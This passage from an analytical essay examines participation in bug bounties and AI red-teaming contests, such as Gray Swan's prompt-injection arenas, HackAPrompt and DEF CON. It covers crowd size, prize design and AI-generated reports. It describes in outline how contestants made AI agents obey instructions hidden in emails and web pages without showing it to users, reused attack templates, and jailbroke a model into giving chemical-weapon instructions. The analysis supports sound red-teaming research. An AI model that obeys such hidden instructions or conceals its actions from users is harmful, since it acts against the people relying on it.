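The market's rapid growth makes the two results easier to reconcile. In the earlier data, a new public programme appeared only about every two months. Walshe and Simpson counted 50 public launches on HackerOne in 2018–2019, and Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that 79% of programmes were private. If the same share of launches was private, about 20 programmes were opening every month. At 0.07 reports lost per launch, an existing programme would lose 1.3 reports a month, out of a typical four. That would be a serious loss, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish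 that it happened.

Sridhar and Ng suggest that HackerOne recruited new hunters, and persuaded existing ones to spend more time on the platform, quickly enough to keep up with the new programmes. If so, individual hunters could have switched programmes constantly without any programme's total falling much. Private programmes, which choose whom to invite, may also have steadier hunters than public ones. Ng worked for HackerOne, whose business depends on persuading customers that a crowded market won't hurt them.

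Sridhar and Ng also estimated that raising the bounty by 1% brings in 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. At that elasticity, doubling the bounty would bring in only 7% to 15% more reports. Walshe and Simpson likewise found that a programme's average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in how many reports it received.

New programmes can attract even hunters who care so little about pay, because their main appeal is that nobody has searched them yet. Under the stopping rule, a launch offers a better chance of finding a bug, while a higher bounty only raises the reward for finding one. A hunter could therefore ignore a 20% rise in bounties at an old programme and still leave at once for a new one.

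The low elasticity may also hide large differences between people. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners, who want experience and exposure, care least about the price, while the best hunters have other offers and care more. Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low because they couldn't adjust for the severity of the bugs.

### A few people find a large share of the faults

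Losing one of the best hunters can hurt a programme more than losing dozens of others. Ryan Ellis and colleagues measured how unevenly bounties were distributed in "Fixing a Hole", a book chapter on 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's own programme over 45 months. According to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins*, which reproduces their figures, the 7% of participants with ten or more findings earned 1,622 bounties, or 39% of the total, while the other 93% earned 2,523.

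The top 1% on HackerOne were six people, who averaged 27 findings each across nearly five programmes. Most participants had one or two findings.

A few years later, Walshe and Simpson found a similar pattern across all of HackerOne. The 100 hunters with the highest reputation had submitted 40,690 of the platform's nearly 72,000 reports, and the top five alone had submitted almost 10%. On Bugcrowd, a rival platform, the top ten hunters had each contributed to an average of 118 programmes. The most productive hunters are therefore also the most mobile, as we would expect if each of them soon runs out of bugs she can find in one programme.

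Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, objected that Ellis and colleagues had only a fragment of the company's data. But he agreed about the imbalance, telling Infosecurity Magazine that top performers were "orders of magnitude" more productive than newcomers (*Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*). He added that many newcomers rise quickly.

Even the top earners in the programmes studied didn't make much. The top seven people in Facebook's programme averaged $34,255 a year, and the top six on HackerOne averaged $16,544. Trail of Bits, a security firm, guesses that many of them are professionals with day jobs who set up automatic scans, collect the quick bounties, and move on. The firm, which sells consulting, recommends hiring consultants instead.

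The number of hunters who leave a programme can be misleading. Losing half of them might barely affect its findings if each had found one fault and would probably never have found another, while losing three others could sharply reduce them. A sponsor can learn little about either risk from group size without also knowing who is in the group.

### What hunters complain about

In surveys and interviews that Akgul and colleagues published in 2023, bug hunters complained of duplicate reports, slow replies and disputed rewards. Only some of these problems depend on the size of the crowd.

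Slow replies make duplicate reports more common, because other hunters can keep finding the same fault, and earning nothing for it, until the sponsor repairs it. In Sridhar and Ng's data, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days. If one new person a week finds the same fault, a 52-day wait produces about seven duplicates and a ten-day wait produces one or two. A large crowd also slows replies if the sponsor doesn't hire more reviewers. However, Sridhar and Ng did not find that programmes with slower repairs received clearly fewer valid reports.

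Disputed rewards are closer to the problem of Hume's two farmers, and can drive away even a programme's only hunter.

Surveys of hunters mainly reach people who are still hunting, so the complaints they record may not explain why others left. Many departures probably have nothing to do with the sponsor. Sridhar and Ng report that the vast majority of hunters work part time and that 27% are full-time students, who may have less free time after they graduate. Ellis and Stevens interviewed hunters for *Bounty Everything* and describe them as gig workers who bear much of the job's risk and insecurity.

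Some people find a fault and never report it. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading hunters in which nearly a quarter had not reported a vulnerability because the company had no policy on reports and they feared legal trouble. A hunter may also sell a fault to someone else. Companies in finance received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the main sectors that Sridhar and Ng compared. Sridhar and Ng suggest that criminals pay more for faults in banks, although banks may instead have better security.

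### When the sponsor stops first

Since 2025, AI tools have let one person send far more reports than before. Several sponsors have closed or paused their bounties while hunters still wanted to continue.

curl is the best-documented case. It had offered bounties through HackerOne since 2019, and Stenberg had considered them a success. But by July 2025, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops*, about 20% of the year's reports were AI "slop", his term for machine-written reports of imaginary or worthless problems. Only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. The volume was modest by the standards of a large company, at around two reports a week, but each one took up the time of a small team.

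The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). Its maintainers wrote that payment had given people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. They tried taking reports through GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

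In April, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15% to 16% were proving to be real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. By May it was getting more than one report a day, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Going from two reports a week with 5% valid to one a day with 15% valid raises the yield from one real vulnerability every ten weeks to about one a week. In October the project planned to fix 22 vulnerabilities in a single release (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*), compared with eight in the release at the end of April.

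After the bounty closed, its unpaid successor received more and better work. Payment may still have mattered, because the AI tools improved during the same months and nobody knows how many reports a paid programme would have attracted. The tools also made the work much easier. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, describes how reporters once struggled to produce a working demonstration of a fault, which now takes "a prompt or two". When the work takes a few minutes instead of an evening, curiosity or a mention in the credits may be reward enough. He wrote that the slop had practically gone by October, and that every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI.

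Google warned in March that its open-source bounty, which paid between $100 and $31,337, was receiving a surge of AI-generated reports, some of them about imaginary or trivial faults, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. On 1 October it announced a freeze on the bounty until 2027, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain. It also encouraged hunters to try its other bounties, so some of the people who disappear from the programme's records will have switched at Google's suggestion.

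Google called the vast majority of the automated reports invalid, while Stenberg calls curl's mostly accurate. Payment may have drawn more junk to Google, but Google and Stenberg may also be using different standards. In another post, Stenberg (2026) estimated that about 43% of curl's reports earlier in the year described ordinary bugs that didn't affect security. Including the real vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of the reports described something worth fixing. A bounty program that pays only for vulnerabilities would have rejected about 85% of them.

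Better reports don't necessarily mean less work for the people who read them, and the volunteers who receive them may now be the ones at risk of burning out. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told an audience that reviewers can dismiss obvious nonsense quickly but need hours or days to assess a detailed, plausible report. He quoted an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. In the May post, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

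Other sponsors have drawn different conclusions. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for faults in widely used open-source software, had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 when it stopped taking new submissions, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It had spent 80% of that money on finding faults and 20% on fixing them, and HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between the two. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how HackerOne and its competitors have begun to vet hunters more strictly and filter reports with AI.

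Hunters in Wordfence's bounty for faults in WordPress software are also using AI more. They said they had used it in 16% of their reports in late November 2025 and in about 66% by the following spring, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). These figures rely on hunters' own statements, so the true shares may be higher.

The number of reports is no longer even a rough guide to how many people are working or how hard. One person with a good tool can send more reports in a weekend than a dozen careful hunters could in a month, and may do less work than any of them, so a sponsor could lose most of its hunters and still see reports rise.

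The tools may also weaken the best argument for a large crowd. Maillart and colleagues thought that extra hunters were valuable because each person's skills reveal different faults. Stenberg now sees duplicate reports so closely matched that he doubts people could have written them independently, and he attributes this to several people running the same tools. If a hundred hunters rely on the same model, the hundredth may find little that is new, but someone still has to read the report.

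## Participation in public red-teaming contests for AI models

Red-teaming contests record effort better than bug bounties do, because the platform logs failed attempts as well as findings. Two contests that Gray Swan ran on its website, the Arena, provide the closest thing to a comparison between a large crowd and a smaller one.

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge had a $171,800 prize pool. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that it ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and drew almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts. In the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, people tried to make AI agents obey instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. It had a $40,000 prize pool, and Dziemian and colleagues count 464 participants and 271,588 attempts.

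| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money per participant | $86 | $86 |
| Attempts per participant | 900 | 585 |
| Attempts per participant per day | 30 | 28 or 42 |
| Attempts per participant for each pairing of a model and a target | 0.9 | 1.1 |

People in the larger contest made about 50% more attempts each, which is the opposite of what free riding predicts, but they also had more time. The larger contest lasted 30 days. The smaller one lasted three weeks, or two if the count of attempts leaves out a short opening round, as the main results do. Per day, each person in the larger contest made slightly more attempts than each person in the smaller one if the smaller contest is counted as three weeks, but a good deal fewer if it is counted as two.

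The larger contest also offered more to attack, with up to 968 pairings of its 22 models and 44 targets, compared with at most 533 pairings in the smaller contest. After adjusting for this difference, the smaller crowd put in slightly more effort.

An attempt also didn't take the same amount of work in both contests. In the smaller one, an attack usually had to make the model misbehave without leaving any sign of it in the model's reply to the user, which may have taken more thought. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and target, while the larger contest's total appears to include them. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so resending a failed attack is sensible, but it would raise only the larger contest's count.

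Prize money was $86 per entrant in both contests, which helps separate two of the predictions. In the standard model of a prize contest, each person in a large field puts in effort worth roughly the prize divided by the number of entrants. If entrants compete for the money, effort per head should therefore be the same in both contests. If they free ride, it should be lower in the larger one. The records show no clear fall, but they couldn't rule one out, because there are only two contests and they differ in length, tasks and counting methods.

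The larger contest had 4.3 times the prize pool and 4.3 times as many participants, but promotion also helped draw people. *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, an announcement of the 2025 contest, offered entrants better odds of winning one of five laptops if they invited friends. It also advertised a pool of "$130K+", so people who joined early were responding to a smaller sum than the organiser eventually paid.

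Other contests paid less per attempt. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a month-long contest with $10,000 in prizes, in which hundreds of people submitted nearly 330,000 prompts. That is about 3 cents a prompt, compared with 10 cents an attempt in Gray Swan's larger contest and 15 in its smaller one. HackAPrompt, held in 2023, drew more than 2,800 people and over 600,000 prompts. Its prizes came to $37,500, or about 6 cents a prompt, according to Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*. Simpler tasks probably explain some of the difference, since a person can try to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret phrase many times in an evening.

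### Fifty people did most of the work

Few participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made close to the average of 585 attempts. The 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 made about 79 each. At a minute per attempt, that would be about 80 hours of work for each of the most active people and a little over one hour for each of the others.

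If those 414 participants had never signed up, the contest would have lost only 12% of its attempts, and attempts per participant would have been eight times higher. A heavily advertised contest could therefore have few attempts per participant even if its enthusiasts worked as hard as those in other contests.

It seems unlikely that the 414 were free riding, because someone content to leave the work to others has no need to register, let alone spend an hour attacking models. Her share of the extra safety is also no smaller after 79 attempts than it was before the first. Free riding may explain why many people never entered, but the records don't include those people.

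Discouragement is more plausible. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a small number of skilled participants, and a newcomer might well give up on seeing how far ahead they were. But the less active participants don't seem to have been worse at red-teaming. The 50 people with the most findings produced about 88% of the total, so the 50 with the most attempts can't have produced more than that. The other 414 therefore succeeded at roughly the same rate per attempt as the 50 most active, or a better one. They averaged about 2.5 findings each, although many of them may have found nothing, and they may have picked easier models.

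Casual participants had little financial reason to stay. Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people won cash in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, about 8% of those who took part. The top ten people on the main leaderboard together received about $53,700, or 31% of the pool. The organiser divided $45,000 of the pool equally among findings. If all of the roughly 62,000 findings qualified, each earned about 72 cents, far below the $5 in the organiser's example. A person with ten findings would have made about $7, less than the $100 minimum payout.

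Many of the 414 were perhaps just curious. People who want to see what it is like to break an AI model can find out in an hour, and would leave at about the same point whether the contest had 50 people or 5,000. Totals can't distinguish them from people who gave up on the leaderboard, but the times of their attempts might, because discouraged people should tend to leave after falling behind.

Enjoyment can also keep people contributing. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer, started breaking models for fun and entered more than 1,000 of the Arena's challenges in almost a year, according to *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*. That is about three a day. Someone who finds it funny when a model fails has little reason to care how many others are trying.

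The top contestants may stop because they have finished. The five leaders of the Agent Red Teaming Challenge tied on 924 findings each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 44 targets multiplied by 21 models, they had probably made every model that counted fail on every target. Repeating a success earned no points, so they would have had nothing left to score. An analyst who looked only at when each person made their last attempt might record the most dedicated contestants as early leavers.

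The contestant in fourth place won $9,262 in total, about $1,900 more than the winner, because separate prizes rewarded such things as being the first to break a particular model. Someone with no hope of topping the main leaderboard could therefore still have had a good reason to continue.

### Why successes kept coming

In bug bounties, findings become scarcer as a programme ages. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, however, findings rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so a late attempt was about as likely to succeed as an early one.

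One reason is that nobody repairs the models during a contest. Suppose a model has ten faults and 100 people each find all of them. A bounty would record ten findings and many duplicates, and once the developer repaired the faults, latecomers would have nothing to report. A contest that credits each person separately would record 1,000 findings, and its success rate could hold steady long after people stopped discovering anything new.

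Contestants also reuse attacks that work. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 near copies of one template, all from the same person, which together worked on 21 targets and nine models. For several models, the success rate rose for a while after a few thousand attempts, possibly because people had found an effective approach and were applying it elsewhere. The organiser also released new targets during the contest, so contestants could try their old methods on them.

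The contest results differ from the bounty results partly because the contest figures count findings per attempt, while the bounty figures count findings per week. If half the contestants had left after the first week and the rest had continued as before, weekly findings would have halved without any change in the success rate. We therefore can't infer from a steady success rate whether volunteers stayed. The rate could also stay steady because opposing changes cancel out, such as people improving with practice while using up the targets they find easy.

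Because faults aren't repaired during a contest, a contestant deciding whether to spend another evening on it doesn't face the risk, present in a bounty, that rivals will use up the faults before she reaches them. Rivals can still reduce her share of the money and push her down the rankings. If people did leave larger contests sooner, rivals using up the faults would be a less likely explanation than in a bounty.

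Contestants also kept attacking the hard targets. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, they made 118,905 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than on any other model, although only about one in 62 succeeded. They made 76,228 attempts on Llama 3.3 70B, where one in 15 succeeded. The organiser had hidden the models' names, so fame doesn't explain the difference. The scoring may explain it, because contestants who had finished with the easy models could earn more points only from the hard ones.

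### From signing up to finishing

Other events show more clearly where people drop out. HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs security training, held a ten-day event in September 2025 with 11 challenges of increasing difficulty. Participants submitted a hidden code to prove they had solved each one. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one challenge, and 72 solved all 11.

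They call the 217 "active". The other 287 include both people who tried and failed and people who never tried. In the logs for the whole event, 344 challenge launches ended without a solution, and at least 96 of those came from active participants who failed the last challenge. The other 287 people therefore made at most 248 launches, so at least 39 of them never opened a challenge. The true number is probably much higher.

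Participants who started usually continued, and half of the active participants solved at least ten challenges. Their median time to a first solution was about 19 minutes from opening a challenge but 13.6 hours from the start of the event, so the main delay was in starting.

Whether participants attempted the final challenge depended heavily on how they had done on the earlier ones. All 124 people who finished with at least ten solutions opened it, and 73 solved it. Of the 93 with fewer solutions, 46 opened it and only one solved it. Everyone was in the same crowd of 504, so crowd size can't explain why some stopped before others. Difficulty is the obvious candidate, although some people may have run out of time.

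Every participant in Singapore's 2026 challenge contributed. According to the *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency that organised it, more than 80 red-teamers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries spent three hours on seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language. All of them solved at least one challenge in each language, and six people solved all seven in both. The contest offered only token prizes, and a solution was worth fewer points as more people found it.

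Differences in recruitment, as well as group size, could explain why the group of 80 had much better participation than the group of 504, so the comparison is not clear support for Hume. Partner institutes had nominated the 80, who travelled to Singapore and had hands-on training before the contest, so the group included few people who were likely to drop out. Most of the 504 had nothing to lose by registering for an online event and forgetting about it.

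Far more people dropped out of OpenAI's 2025 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest opened on 5 August with $500,000 in prizes for finding new faults in gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on most laptops. Teams of up to five had 21 days to submit a single entry, and ten winning teams would split the money equally, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025). MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries.

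Even if all 600 teams had five members, only about 3,000 people would have submitted anything, so roughly half or more of the participants submitted nothing. If most entries came from individuals, that share is closer to nine in ten. Some of these people may have worked hard, since they could test the model on their own computers, where the organisers had no record of their attempts. The organisers therefore couldn't distinguish someone who searched for three weeks without finding anything worth writing up from someone who signed up and did nothing more.

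With 600 entries competing for ten $50,000 prizes, each entry had on average about a 1 in 60 chance of winning, for an expected value of about $830. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner, one of the entrants who presented their work afterwards, was glad that so many people had entered "despite slim odds of winning". If entrants judged the contest by the odds rather than the average payout, a hundred prizes of $5,000 might have attracted more finished entries.

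Yanni's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* describes the prizes in HackAPrompt 2.0, the successor to the 2023 contest. The organiser set aside $30,000 to share among successful submissions and another $40,000 for "cards" worth $500 each. A participant won a card by submitting the shortest successful prompt, and lost both the card and the money to anyone who produced a shorter one.

In a bounty, the first valid report determines who gets paid. In the contest, a card holder could still be beaten before it closed, and a larger crowd made that more likely. She might respond by working on an even shorter prompt, or decide that the prize was too uncertain to be worth pursuing. A larger crowd could therefore lead some people to keep working and others to quit.

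### Events with little or no pay

Events that offer no payment for findings are closest to the case in Hume's meadow argument. The best-known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, where about 2,200 people tested eight language models. A few top scorers won computer hardware, but the rest were unpaid.

The DEF CON event showed that many strangers will turn up, at least once, to do work that benefits the public. It also offered them company, a new kind of puzzle and a chance to try to break well-known companies' models with permission. Each person had to make way for the next after 50 minutes, so the event doesn't show when people would have chosen to stop.

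Participants in the unpaid online exercise that Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in 2024 could leave at any time. But the chance of a place at the in-person event gave them a private reason to continue and put them in competition with other strong entrants.

Gray Swan also runs a weekly series on the Arena called the Proving Ground, which it has listed as having no prize money. The series could be a better comparison than DEF CON, because the same people can enter paid and unpaid challenges on one website. If they became less active in the Proving Ground as the number of other participants grew, prize money could not explain the decline, but concern about rank still could. So could the hope of being noticed, since Gray Swan promotes the site as a way to find work in AI safety.

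### A smaller pool for harder work

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The prize money was $300,000, seven and a half times as much as in the earlier contest on the same kind of attack. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI funded the contest. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

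Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. He told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that participants in the first contest, in September 2024, could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much harder to break, and attacking an AI agent in a realistic setting takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot.

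An evening's work is now less likely to succeed and takes more effort to set up. Under the stopping rule, both changes would drive people away even from a contest with no rivals. Fredrikson has a business interest in showing that his company's task is difficult, but his explanation fits the HackerOne and Hack The Box event, where people also gave up as the challenges got harder.

The size of Gray Swan's community doesn't show the fall he describes. It reached about 15,000 people, measured by membership of a chat channel, and has stayed there, although Fredrikson said that without a lot of work by the company "it definitely would be shrinking". People who lose interest in a chat channel often stop reading it without leaving, so membership could hold steady while participation collapsed. Membership is also a poor guide to how many people will turn up, since only 464 took part in the Indirect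 Prompt Injection Arena.

Kahn reports that the new site offers beginners' challenges between major contests, training certificates, and invitations for top performers to test real systems. These give people a reason to stay even when they are unlikely to win a prize. They may also attract newcomers who replace some of those who leave, in which case the number of participants could stay stable even if many people leave.

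### The missing test of group size

Most models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of people attacking a model and how often attacks on it succeeded. The comparison resembles a test of group size, but its purpose was to check that some models hadn't looked weaker merely because more people had attacked them.

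This is very weak evidence about volunteers. The groups varied only from 130 to 160 people, and those attacking different models were in the same contest, competing for the same prizes. The groups also overlapped heavily, since with 464 participants and 13 models, the average person must have tried about four models. And the success rate of attacks doesn't measure how hard people worked or when they left.

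No published study seems to follow individual contestants until they leave, or to vary the size of a contest while keeping everything else the same. Bozdemir and colleagues also say that researchers know less about how people behave in these events than about how AI models perform in them.

Some of the data for such a study is already public. The organisers of the 2023 HackAPrompt contest released its prompts, and HackAPrompt has published all submissions from one track of the second contest. Data from DEF CON is available too, though the fixed sessions limit its use. Microsoft has released submissions from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Participants knew all the defences in advance and faced scenarios of differing complexity, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025). These conditions would help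 an analyst separate people who left because a task was hard from those who left for other reasons.

To use any of these, an analyst would need to link each person's attempts and know when they were made. From a collection of successful prompts, an analyst can learn how people broke a model but not who gave up. It would also help to know what the leaderboard showed at the time, since contestants can only respond to rivals they know about.

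Gray Swan's records are probably the most useful, and it has shared those from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI plans to use them to advise on the design of future contests and to improve its own security tests. CAISI could also check whether the same people did less in weeks when more rivals were active. The answer would still be uncertain, because unusually interesting targets may both attract more participants and encourage each of them to do more.

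An organiser could avoid that problem by randomly assigning entrants to leaderboards of 50 or 500 people, much as Baek and Shore did with course forums. Gray Swan already randomises the false names it gives the models, so that each participant sees them in a different order. If both groups had the same targets and the same prize money per head, the organiser could compare how long people kept contributing. Repeating the experiment without prizes or public rankings would show whether group size still mattered.

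## Work that payment per finding leaves unpaid

A bounty gives people a private reason to look for faults, but making a model safer also requires people to explain how an attack works, check that it works more than once, search places where there is probably nothing to find, and report problems that no programme pays for. Hume's argument can still apply to this work, because it benefits many people and often earns nothing for the person who does it.

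### Sharing methods with rivals

A contestant who explains a successful method helps other contestants use it and helps developers learn how widely it works, but it costs her part of her winnings. If a contest divides $15,000 equally among 10,000 findings and she made 100 of them, she earns $150. If she publishes her method and 50 rivals each use it to make another 100 findings, her earnings fall to $100. If 500 rivals do the same, they fall to $25. A larger group gives her more reason to keep quiet because more rivals could use her method, rather than because she expects somebody else to do the sharing.

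In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. Four groups each came from a single person, and nine people contributed to the fifth. Contestants may have been guarding their best methods or following rules against sharing. The nine may also have arrived at similar attacks independently.

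An organiser records every attempt, so it can recover many methods without relying on anyone to share them voluntarily. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Publishing methods can also do harm. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores a technique higher if it is already public than if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential.

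### Documenting and reproducing faults

Good documentation takes the reporter's time and mainly benefits the developer and its users. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them that to repair a fault they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it. A form that asks for all this speeds up the repair, but people are less likely to complete it.

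A bounty pays for some of this work, because analysts reject reports they can't reproduce. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, however, one success was enough, so contestants had no financial reason to check whether an attack was reliable. The organisers checked afterwards by rerunning up to 2,679 successful attacks on each of 15 models, for a total of about 39,000 tests. Many attacks failed even against the model they had originally worked on.

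Crowd size should make little difference to documentation, because only the finder knows what she did. A larger crowd can help with reproduction, because a second hunter who independently reports the same fault confirms that it is real and that others can find it. Her duplicate report normally earns nothing.

### Checking places where faults are rare

A bug hunter who spends a week testing a login page and finds nothing has given the developer some reason to trust it. She isn't paid for that week, and the developer won't know about the search unless she reports it.

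A larger crowd can help here, because rivalry pushes people out of crowded areas. Suppose the faults in one part of a product are worth $9,000 in rewards and those in a second part $1,000. Hunters in each part share its rewards equally, and a search costs each hunter $100 worth of time. With ten hunters, nine would search the first part and one the second, and each would earn $1,000. With 100 hunters, ten would search the second part, and everyone would earn just enough to cover the cost of searching. But if a part's faults were worth only $50 in total, nobody would search it, however many hunters there were.

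Contests preserve more of the value of failed searches. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and never beat it in 24 of the 37 main scenarios. They averaged about 320 attempts per scenario, though the effort was uneven. They made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model, so they may have preferred the easier target. But in the larger 2025 contest, one of the hardest models to beat received the most attempts.

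### Reporting faults that no programme covers

Many AI companies offer no reward for reporting faults that ordinary users are likely to meet, or even a place to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of the 264 AI companies it studied had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Where policies addressed particular faults, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% accepted hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Yet most of the public incidents the paper examined concerned harmful or misleading content.

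A reporter may spend hours on a fault outside a programme's scope without getting a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automatic response. Reporters may also face legal risk, since searching for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use.

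Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. If they are right, a single report could protect many people.

This is the closest of the four kinds of work to Hume's meadow. Millions of users might see the same harmful answer, and each can suppose that someone else has reported it. Group size may still matter less than the effort required. In Diekmann's Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gains more from the result than she gives up, but that probably isn't true of someone who spends an hour on a form for a tiny share of extra safety. She would then have no selfish reason to report, even if she were the only witness. The people who do report must have some other motive, such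 as public spirit or a wish for credit, and a larger crowd is more likely to include some of them.

### Can small payments drive out goodwill?

If this work depends on goodwill, a sponsor that pays for findings might weaken that goodwill. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave the best-known evidence for this worry in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave 160 Israeli students a 50-question test and paid each of them 60 shekels for taking part. Students who were offered nothing more averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those offered a further tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1, while those offered one shekel averaged 34.7 and those offered three averaged 34.1.

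Their second experiment is closer to volunteering. Pairs of school pupils collected money for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs raised an average of 239 shekels. The experimenters promised to pay other pairs a percentage of what they raised, without taking it from the donations. Pairs promised 1% collected an average of 154 shekels, and pairs promised 10% collected 219. The higher payment made up most of the loss, but the pupils promised it still didn't raise more than the unpaid pupils.

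Blood donors have responded differently. In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim tested rewards for donors with the American Red Cross. People offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 were more likely to give blood, and larger rewards had more effect. The rewards had no long-term effect, so they didn't seem to reduce people's willingness to donate later. The responses may differ because people see a gift card as thanks but a 1% commission as a poor wage.

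By that comparison, the roughly 72 cents paid per finding from the equally divided part of the 2025 prize pool looks like a poor wage, though contestants could also win much larger prizes. Nobody ran the same contest without payment to test its effect. When curl stopped paying for reports, it received more and better ones, but AI tools were improving at the same time.

The complaints that Barton-Cooper and Gleave collect from security researchers are mostly about the conditions attached to payment. The OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require a non-disclosure agreement. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Someone discussing OpenAI's biology bounty online called it "a lot to ask", even though the subject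 closely matched their interests. A few remarks can't show how common this view is, but a public-spirited researcher could plausibly accept a small reward and still refuse to sign the agreement.

Anthropic has also opened an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model, which anyone can join without such an agreement. If Anthropic published how many people reported to each programme and how often they returned, we could begin to separate the effect of payment from the effect of the conditions attached to it. The comparison would be rough, because the two programmes need different expertise.

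### Who draws up the plan

Hume's thousand owners also had to agree on a plan. In a red-teaming contest, the organiser draws one up for the participants. For the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan worked with the UK institute and several developers to write 41 scenarios. Each specified the job a user had given the AI agent, where an attacker could insert text, the harmful action to bring about, and what counted as success. Four scenarios formed a trial round, and the other 37 arrived in two waves, so the organiser could direct participants to new work without asking them to organise it.

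Judging was automatic, so participants didn't have to agree on results. The website also listed the models in a random order for each person and selected the first by default, which spread the people who kept the default across the models. The 2025 contest had several leaderboards, which gave people different goals.

Participants still chose their own targets, and some models and scenarios got much more attention than others. Dziemian and colleagues want future contests to spread attention more evenly. An organiser could, for example, raise the reward for targets that people have neglected so far.

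Higher rewards wouldn't get contestants to test what the plan left out. Each attack had to work in a single turn, so contestants could earn nothing for a weakness that appears only over a long conversation. The organisers also asked some companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models, which left those filters untested. Developers helped write the scenarios, so they influenced what the crowd looked for. A varied crowd could contribute new methods, but not new ideas about which harms to test. An open bounty leaves hunters freer to choose what to test, but its sponsor can't tell which areas nobody has tested.

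### When one company's finding helps another

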